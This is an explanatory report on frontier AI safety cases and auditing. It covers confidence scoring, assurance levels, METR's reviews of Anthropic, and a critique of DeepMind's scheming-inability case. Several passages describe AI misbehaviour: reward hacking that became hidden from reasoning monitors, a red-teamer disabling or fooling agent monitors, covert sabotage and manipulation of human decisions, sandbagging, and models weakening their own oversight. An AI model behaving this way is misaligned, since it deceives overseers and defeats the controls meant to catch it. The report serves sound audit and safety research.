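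A rough calculation shows how demanding the formulas are. With 110 items of evidence, the average in Diemert and Weber's sample, and 99.3% confidence in each, multiplying the confidences gives about 46%, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 23%. Real cases may do better, because some claims have several separate lines of support and can still hold if one fails. Still, if a developer reports 95% confidence in a large safety case, either its evidence is extraordinarily strong or its assessors scored it generously.

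Critics object that nobody has shown such numbers are right. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve proposals for quantifying confidence, five based on Bayesian networks and five on Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar. Diemert and Weber report that Graydon and Holloway found "no empirical evidence of scalability" in the papers they reviewed, and doubted that techniques requiring substantial effort at every step of the argument would be feasible. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* lists the measurement of confidence among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0.

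Diemert and Weber's analysis partly answers the concern about effort. For a case of about 350 nodes, they estimate an assessor would need 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with a Dempster-Shafer method. They calculated these figures from a model rather than by timing real assessors. They assumed five minutes to judge each item of evidence, thirty seconds for each decision about how belief moves up the argument, and that four in five steps can use a default setting. Without defaults, Certus could require more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

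Judging the evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours with Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method takes longer mainly because the assessor has to judge both whether each item is acceptable and how sure they are. The calculation therefore takes fairly little time once somebody has read the evidence, which any serious assessment requires. Five minutes is very little time for a technical report, so a real assessment could take much longer with any of the methods.

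Accuracy is harder to establish than effort. The weather forecaster can be 95% confident because past forecasts can be checked. Safety cases have no comparable record, because there are few of them, each describes a different system, and the accidents that would prove one wrong are rare. If a developer reported 95% confidence, a year without a serious crash in its vehicles would not show whether 95% was a better figure than 80%.

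Supporters have a more modest use for the numbers. The Assurance 2.0 manifesto suggests that writers of an unfinished case assign deliberately exaggerated values, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, and then change them one at a time to see which claims affect the total most. The values don't need to be accurate for this purpose. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence, but concluded that trying to do so can improve a safety case because it forces the writers to look for doubts. The numbers can therefore help a developer decide what to work on next, but a total above 95% is not yet a good basis for approving a launch.

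### Do assessors agree?

All these schemes depend on people giving similar scores to similar evidence. If one assessor scores a set of records 1 and another scores it 3, the choice between an average and a minimum hardly matters. The AVSC best practice and the scoring tables by Schnelle and colleagues should help, but neither abstract reports a test of whether two assessors independently reach the same scores. A developer could run this test with little effort by giving the same fifty claims to two of its assessors and comparing their scores before they discuss them.

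*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between language models by having four models review four assurance cases. The cases covered a lane management system, an infusion pump for pain relief, the security of a messaging server, and the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. Each model rated each case from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (full of errors) on four criteria, including whether a reader could follow the argument and whether the argument withstood criticism. With three styles of prompt and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews.

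As in the worked example, the models' average ratings were fairly close, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their agreement on individual ratings was very poor. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and most were below zero.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Adding step-by-step guidance and a sample review to a bare prompt raised the models' kappa from −0.15 to 0.15 on the criterion about criticism of the argument, but lowered it from 0.06 to −0.08 on the criterion about correct notation.

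These values support only limited conclusions. Kappa in its usual form treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5, so it can be low when ratings cluster around the middle of the scale. The sample was small, with only four cases. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. The study didn't measure how well human experts agree on the same cases, so it can't show whether the models were worse than people. One researcher rated the quality of all 960 reviews alone, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague.

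The written comments were more useful than the ratings. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the infusion pump case had no evidence for its claim to have dealt with the danger of overdose, and suggested adding pump test results or clinical data. The models also produced fabrications, including references to parts of a case that didn't exist, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. Such a model may be a good way to find unsupported claims, which a person can then check in a minute or two, but using its ratings as scores would be riskier.

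Barrett and colleagues give language models a larger role by using them in place of the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which a panel gives estimates, considers the reasons behind them and revises them. The models estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument. The aim is to make the estimates reproducible and the reasoning open to inspection. Reproducibility is an advantage over an expert's intuition, but a panel of models could produce the same wrong answer every time, particularly if the models learned from similar data.

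### Can evidence be judged without its claim?

Waymo's own work contains an objection to scoring evidence independently. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that evidence has meaning and credibility only in relation to the argument it serves. Two years later, a team that included some of the same people proposed assessing the status of evidence independently of the claim.

The test report in the worked example has a status of 1 because it describes software that a later version has replaced. If the claim were instead that the team tested the earlier version before approval, the same report would be the right evidence and would deserve a 3. Whether a report is out of date, and whether its scenarios are representative, depends on what the developer uses it to prove.

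An assessor can check other properties without knowing which claim cites the report, such as whether it is complete, whether the right person approved it, whether it identifies the software version, and whether the raw data still exist. The assessor can also judge much of the report's technical quality this way, for instance whether the team checked its simulator against real braking distances. The two positions are compatible if evidence status covers only these properties and the assessor considers relevance, coverage and age when scoring the claim. In the example, the report would then have a status of 3, and its age would count against the claim about the current release.

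Alternatively, assessors could give the report a separate status for every claim that cites it. This would keep the 1 in the example and show the reason for it beside the claim. But assessors could no longer change just one score when engineers replace a camera, and the score would no longer be independent in any useful sense. Either convention can work as long as all assessors follow the same one. If some count age under evidence status and others under claim support, two identical reports will have different scores, and an average might penalise one developer twice for a fault and another developer not at all.

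Scoring two things separately also doesn't give them the statistical independence that the product formula requires. If eight sub-claims rely on the same simulator, a fault in its model of wet roads could undermine all eight at once. The formula would treat this as eight unrelated doubts and overstate the total doubt. Understating doubt is more dangerous, and a developer may do this by presenting two lines of support for a claim as independent when both come from that simulator. An assessor who lowers the simulator's score therefore has to rescore the support for every claim that relies on it.

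## What can an auditor check at a frontier AI developer?

Most of the documents frontier developers produce fit one of Waymo's three scores, though developers don't write them for that purpose. Safety frameworks can give a claim procedural support, and run logs, approvals and incident records can give it implementation support. Capability test and red-teaming results are evidence. Outsiders can read the frameworks and a selection of the test results, but very few of the implementation records.

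| What the auditor scores | What the developer produces | What is public | What only insiders and contracted auditors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | Safety framework and internal procedures | The framework | Release checklists, detailed instructions for staff |
| Implementation support | Run logs, approvals, incident records | Incidents that the company discloses | Training and testing logs, decision records, the full incident history |
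| Evidence status | Evaluation results, red-team reports | Summaries, often with redactions | Raw results, unredacted reports, versions of the model without safeguards |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list most of the items in the last column among the things a company could open to auditors. They want outside experts to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, much as accountants check a company's books. They think publishing more would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the details secret and only experts can interpret them.

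### Frameworks as the written process

Under their companies' frameworks, staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic must all look for dangerous capabilities and respond to them, but the frameworks differ in how much an auditor could hold each company to.

Google describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a set of protocols built around Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against such levels for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each level, an auditor can check whether Google ran the assessment, what it found, and whether it responded as required.

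OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as adopted in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. GPT-6 Astra has since reached Critical for cyber capability. Safeguards switched on only at launch would not meet the requirement for that level, so an auditor would want records from well before the release date.

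Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now relies heavily on the risk reports described earlier. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers "some of our highest-priority goals". Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, points out that the roadmap has no goal for alignment. Anthropic still does a good deal of work on alignment, but an auditor would have no goal in the roadmap to score its progress against, just as there was no written procedure to check the engineer's scenario reviews against.

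Specific rules are easier to check than vague ones. If a framework requires a test before every release, an auditor can compare the dates. If it requires "sufficient" safeguards, the auditor can establish who approved them and what they had read, but must judge separately whether the safeguards were good enough. A developer could therefore get full marks for following its framework even if two competent reviewers disagree about whether the release was safe.

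### What outsiders can see of the practice

A promise to publish something is the easiest kind for the public to check. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety-testing document it appeared to have promised to the US government and at international summits. Fortune later reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model. Google then published a six-page model card, which one governance expert called "meager".

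Part of this dispute was about how the promise was worded. If a company promises a report for each major release, someone has to decide whether an early version that the public can already use counts as a major release. A rule requiring the report before anyone outside the company gained access would have easily settled the question. Google's documentation has grown a great deal since then, and the report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long.

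Most of what happens inside a developer leaves no public trace. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months, which became public because Anthropic disclosed it. Even an outsider who had read the company's entire framework during that period could not have noticed.

Voluntary disclosures are also an unrepresentative sample, because a company that looks hard for its own mistakes and reports them will appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't look. An auditor should therefore treat the number of disclosed incidents with caution and try to find out how the company searches for incidents.

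### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Frontier models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Google's practice is not to penalise what a model writes there, since a model could learn to hide its intentions without behaving any better. But Google disclosed in October 2026 that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

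These shortcuts are known as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. According to the safety report figures that Cheng quotes, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61% during training, while features of solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning that the model didn't mention them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

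As a rough calculation, if the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible in this way. The model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout that run, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so these figures do not show that Gemini 4 Argon itself learned to conceal anything.

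Suppose an auditor is scoring the claim that "Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning". Google has stated the practice, which gives the claim some procedural support. Internal documents could add more, for example by showing that engineers have to check what a penalty applies to before they start a run. Implementation support is incomplete, because Google mistakenly penalised the reasoning in at least one run. To score it properly, the auditor would need to know how many other runs Google has checked for the same mistake, and above all whether they include the runs that produced its released models.

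The team in the earlier example of the quarterly scenario review probably knew it had stopped doing something. At Google, nobody seems to have decided to depart from the practice, so everyone involved could have sincerely told an interviewer that Google doesn't penalise reasoning. TÜV SÜD's audit at Waymo included interviews, but to find a mistake like this, an auditor has to look at the settings and logs of the training runs. An automatic check at the start of each run would be even better.

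### When the written rule changes

A developer can also change its written process. The best-known part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was a commitment to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

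Critics see this as Anthropic abandoning a safety promise once it became expensive. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitments among their reasons. According to The Next Web, the signatories complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

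Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping gives rivals an advantage. Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on any other voluntary commitment, from Anthropic or another developer, that could come to conflict with the developer's interests.

The same conduct can break one version of a developer's framework and comply with the next. For example, continuing to train a model without adequate safeguards might have violated the developer's policy in January but complied with it in March. Implementation support could even rise when a company removes a demanding rule, because the remaining rules are easier to follow. An auditor should therefore record which version applied on the date in question, list any commitments the company has since removed, and treat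 whether the new rule is good enough as a separate judgement.

Another weakness of conditional commitments is that there is no record of anyone keeping them until the condition arises, so until then an auditor can check only the preparations, such as whether anyone has the authority to halt a training run and whether staff have rehearsed halting one.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it. The dates in the last column are estimates they made in January 2026.

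| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of several versions of a model, limited internal information, written statements from the company | Standard tests and a review of documents found no glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice, capabilities that only skilled testers could bring out, any deliberate concealment | Now |
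| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, incident history, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | There are no major undisclosed training runs, and the company isn't cutting significant corners | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
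| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most for Waymo's method. At AAL-1, an auditor can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its other documents, but not between its documents and what its staff do. AAL-1 is therefore enough to score procedural support and some of the evidence, but any serious score for implementation support requires AAL-2.

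Google's training error illustrates this. An AAL-1 auditor would receive a written statement about how the company trains its models, which could have been honest but wrong. An AAL-2 auditor would see a sample of the logs and might find the mistake if the sample included that run, but a sample could easily leave out a small experimental run outside any production model. An auditor would have a good chance of finding the mistake only at AAL-3, where every model and process is in scope.

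Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might examine the public version of a model and never see an internal version with wider permissions. Engineers might also connect the same model to a new tool or relax a filter, so that the audit describes a configuration no longer in use. The braking report on superseded software had a similar problem, but a car's software changes at identifiable releases, while an AI service can change at any time. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

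Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing. The shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to let outsiders see how they train their models are probably bigger obstacles. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

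### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review at Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, but the classification fits because METR examined one risk assessment using some confidential material and didn't investigate the company as a whole.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage the work of their users or developers and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, and METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. However, no release depended on the report, which made it easier for Anthropic to invite criticism. Anthropic (2025) described the report as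 "not currently load-bearing" under its policy because Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold for automating AI research.

METR was more critical the following year in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the 11 February version, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted text. It found the evidence generally clear but had "issues with the strength of reasoning and analysis" in multiple places. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the set of tests for bad intentions. METR thought those tests might miss some misbehaviour because the model could recognise that it was being tested.

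The third review, from May 2026, covered a section of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Anthropic shared further confidential material for this review, and METR also used some from a previous one. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It did not find that the risk was high, and a better argument might have supported the same conclusion.

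Anthropic responded to both 2026 reviews with revisions. On 3 March it gave METR a new version of the sabotage report, which METR reviewed separately, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match its content. METR (2026) also wrote an updated review of the section on automated research to account for the changes it anticipated, but still found the support inadequate.

METR (2026) includes an original and a later review of the section on automated research, and recommends that readers use the original because it describes the report as METR first received it. Each pair of METR reviews has an appendix on how the two versions differ. Other auditors should also publish both reviews. If a company can correct its document before the auditor's findings appear, and the auditor publishes only a final score, nobody can tell how good the document was when the company was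 relying on it.

All three reviews concern arguments and evidence, and an auditor could write them without knowing whether Anthropic's staff follow their own procedures. METR came closer to that question in another project, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). The researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors this way.

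This test went beyond both of Waymo's support scores, because a capable attacker could get past Anthropic's monitors even if Anthropic had a written rule that they must run and complete logs proving that they did. The qualification about notes also matters, because the arrangement's safety depends on models continuing to write down what they plan. A developer could lose that advantage through a training error like Google's.

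Other reviewers have had much less to work with. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review done with limited contact with the company and no access to its supporting safety-engineering documents. In METR's exercise with four developers in early 2026, the companies could not veto publication, but METR described the exercise as a pilot that was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

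All of this access is voluntary, including at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of each risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into duties. So far they have mostly required developers to write their processes down.

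| Regime | Written process | Proof of application | Judgement of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, a public framework | Indirectly, through incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No, beyond the developer's own assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, a public framework | Indirectly, through incident reports within 72 hours | No, beyond the developer's own assessments |
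| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Yes | Yes, through annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on how far the auditors go |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, a framework for the regulator | Yes, through the developer's own yearly check | Yes, in a report on each model, usually with outside evaluation |

California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about how they are carrying them out. It does not require them to routinely prove that they comply. The state would normally learn of a failure from an incident report or an employee, so a developer that ignored its own framework without causing an incident could go unnoticed. Developers may also change their frameworks, including by withdrawing a commitment as Anthropic did, but they must publish any material change and a justification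 within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and has a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Incident reports show an auditor where safeguards failed, but a year without any does not show that the safeguards worked, since it could also mean that nobody was looking for incidents.

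The European code is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework is still adequate and whether they have adhered to it, and they must record any instance when they did not. These are separate questions, much like Waymo's, and the developer answers both itself, although the answers go to the EU's AI Office. Before releasing a model, the developer must also give the AI Office its evaluation results and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. Of the four regimes, the code comes closest to requiring a safety case.

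The regimes also cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues find that the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The California and New York laws fully cover only information security and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI, which the code covers in part. An auditor certifying full compliance with SB 53 would therefore vouch for a narrower set of precautions than one certifying full compliance with the code.

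An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted. The first audits are due in 2028, and how much they establish will depend on the access auditors get. If auditors work at AAL-1, with a few weeks and a set of written statements, they will be able to confirm that a developer has a framework but will largely have to take its word that anyone follows it. To check whether the developer follows it, they will need logs, decision records and interviews, which means AAL-2.

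## What does separate scoring show in a published frontier safety case?

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is a good test of Waymo's method because the company published its argument and outsiders have reviewed it in detail. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Google applied the same reasoning to Gemini 3 Pro later that year.

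### The argument

According to Phuong and colleagues, a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight without raising suspicion. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out relevant facts about its setting and use them. The model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, but would need only basic situational awareness. In the rest of the case, Phuong and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

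With H for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness, the argument is:

1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S, or it lacks A.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

Phuong and colleagues base the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to match those people. For situational awareness, they appeal to expert consensus. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names sabotage of code, research and decisions as the three threats the company has in mind.

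The second premise has a safety margin because it holds even if the model has one of the two abilities. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the reader can be 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% confident that the model lacks at least one. But the same company tested both abilities in similar ways. If the model deliberately did badly on the tests (sandbagging), both results could be wrong, and the margin would largely disappear.

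### Sixteen tests

The case relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 50 attempts at each test. It never succeeded on eight of the situational awareness tests, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42%. Its success rates were low on three of the stealth tests but about 44% and 35% on the other two, similar to human performance. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not competent enough at either stealth or situational awareness.

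Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google DeepMind mentions five stealth tests in one passage of its report and four in another, so an assessor would want to know what happened to the fifth. The company ran the tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model, having found no material change in capability between that version and the final one. The assessor would have to decide whether that comparison was good enough, much as with the braking report on superseded software.

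### How the reviewers worked

In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported the findings of six reviewers, some of whom had never worked on a safety case before. Each had spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months between them. They had limited contact with the company. Phuong clarified the top-level claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end.

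The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which aims for an argument so complete that no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-created the framework, so their praise for it is not independent.

The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. They then checked its structure and logic, wrote their own description of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe to offset the writers' confirmation bias.

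Many of the main problems were visible on the first reading. The reviewers say that if they had worked closely with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the rest. A developer willing to respond could therefore learn a good deal from a short review.

The reviewers also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, and commended Google DeepMind for releasing the tests. They still held the case to the strict standard of a deployment decision.

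### What exactly is the claim?

The top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text around it is only about harm from scheming by a model used inside the company. Read literally, the claim also rules out disasters that a misaligned model causes openly or by accident, and the argument does not address those.

Phuong and colleagues give examples of "severe harm", including persuasion and cyberattacks, but do not define the term or set a threshold. Another Google DeepMind paper describes severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and leaves the threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own, and settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Buhl and colleagues' sketch used a threshold of 1,000 deaths, so two competent auditors could easily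 judge the same evidence against different standards.

It is also unclear which system the case covers. An employee might use Gemini with a memory, access to internal tools, and software that monitors what it does. The reviewers' description of such a system has eleven components, from the person who sets the task to the procedure for responding to an incident. In their view, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. That is a little harsh, because the company ran the tests with added software that prompted the model to plan and reflect. But most of the tests took place in a single session, and a model with a memory could learn about its setting over many sessions.

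The deployment is just as vague, because "internal deployment" could mean within Google DeepMind or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers rated the hazard by the three factors that carmakers use under ISO 26262: how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well anyone could control it. They concluded that the case needed a high level of rigour even if the term meant only Google DeepMind.

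The reviewers also could not tell what the case was for. They listed fourteen possible purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, encouraging further research and heading off regulation. By November 2025, Google DeepMind was using the inability argument to discount a worrying result. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied in a later report that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

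Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers point out that the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google is actively trying to improve. A model that understands its setting and plans well is a better assistant, so ordinary product development could unintentionally invalidate the case.

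### Can ordinary oversight prevent a disaster?

The stealth requirement depends on the claim that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Phuong and colleagues label their support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model with employees, with no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data. Elsewhere, the paper informally describes code, research and decision sabotage, but those descriptions do not show that oversight works.

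The reviewers offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a change that the usual checks failed to stop, and doing so took no skill at hiding.

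Knight Capital is the weaker example, since its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike passes that threshold, but Google DeepMind could reply that an outage does not "significantly harm humanity", and nobody can settle the matter without a definition of that phrase. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could repeat them at will. But they do undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because a saboteur who can do enough damage with one change only has to get that change approved.

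The comparison between models and employees has other problems. A model can work faster than people can check, and many copies can share the same flaw. A model that helps write the monitoring software could weaken the oversight meant to catch it or its successors. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of attempts.

Some routes to harm may not require stealth or situational awareness. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to the settings of a live service, and a colleague approves its changes without noticing that they make a serious outage more likely. Both abilities would help a hostile model here, but the outage could happen without them. The scenario matters because the top-level claim is broad enough to include it, though it is not a counterexample to an argument about scheming.

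Some of the same people tried to reuse the case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They took Google DeepMind's case as a possible component of the company's own safety case, but withdrew its assumption about oversight and developed a new argument for how the company would oversee the code, including how quickly staff could respond to a problem and what would happen to code already in shipped products. A customer usually knows more about such matters than the model's developer, so if a case is vague about deployment, customers have to do much of the work themselves.

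### How much do the test results prove?

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the idea behind likelihood ratios. They reported their answers in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective.

The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in a real deployment. Likewise, for situational awareness, they gave moderate support to the claim that the model does not reliably show the behaviour these tests measure, but weak support to the claim that it lacks basic awareness in use.

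The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on a single task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Two of the five stealth tests provide most of the support. A third test's result could equally reflect poor planning, and the reviewers judged that the remaining two count weakly against the claim.

The cited literature also supports less than the case needs. Phuong and colleagues cite two works for the claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The first supports the claim that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The second also describes ways a model can go wrong without any situational awareness.

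Even a wider set of tests would leave a large gap in the evidence. The reviewers say that engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems capable of severe harm, and that no known method can do this only by observing a system's behaviour from outside. If 50 independent attempts at sabotage all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6% at the 95% confidence level, which is far from that standard and a high rate for sabotage.

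The reviewers list 20 defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them. By the reviewers' labels, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already raised ten of these, including sandbagging, noisy human results, and commercial pressure to weaken oversight. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

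The published review includes no separate response from the company. After Phuong's clarification, the reviewers understood that the top-level claim was deliberately broad because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the case even more dependent on the assumption about oversight. Google DeepMind had already said in November 2025 that its approach to misalignment was exploratory and that these tests had no explicit risk acceptance criteria. The reviewers may therefore have applied a stricter standard than the company was aiming for, but a test result cannot establish that a risk is acceptable without a criterion for acceptance.

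### Scoring four claims

The scores below are the author's illustration, not Waymo's or the reviewers'. Each score is none, poor, fair or good. Evidence status measures the quality of each item of evidence by itself, regardless of its relevance to the claim.

| Claim | Procedural support | Implementation support | Evidence status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under default oversight cannot cause severe harm | **None.** The case does not specify who reviews work, who can block it or how staff escalate a problem | **None.** It contains no records of oversight in practice | **Poor.** The "threat modelling and examples" are a short analogy |
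| Severe harm through scheming requires basic situational awareness | **None.** The case cites a consensus without a method for establishing one | **None.** There is no survey of experts or search for counterexamples | **Good.** Both cited works are public and open to checking |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | **Good.** Google DeepMind published the tests and the comparison with people | **Good.** It reported results from 50 attempts on a dated version | **Fair.** The human results are few and noisy |
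| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness | **Fair.** There are eleven published tests, but the pass mark is somewhat arbitrary | **Good.** It reported results from 50 attempts on a dated version | **Fair.** The results are clear, but there were no measures against sandbagging |

Separate scoring works well for the claim about oversight, because it would show Google DeepMind that it needs to write down who checks the model's work and what they can stop, then collect records of them doing it. The claim about the model's situational awareness needs a different fix, because the company already has a process for it and has followed it.

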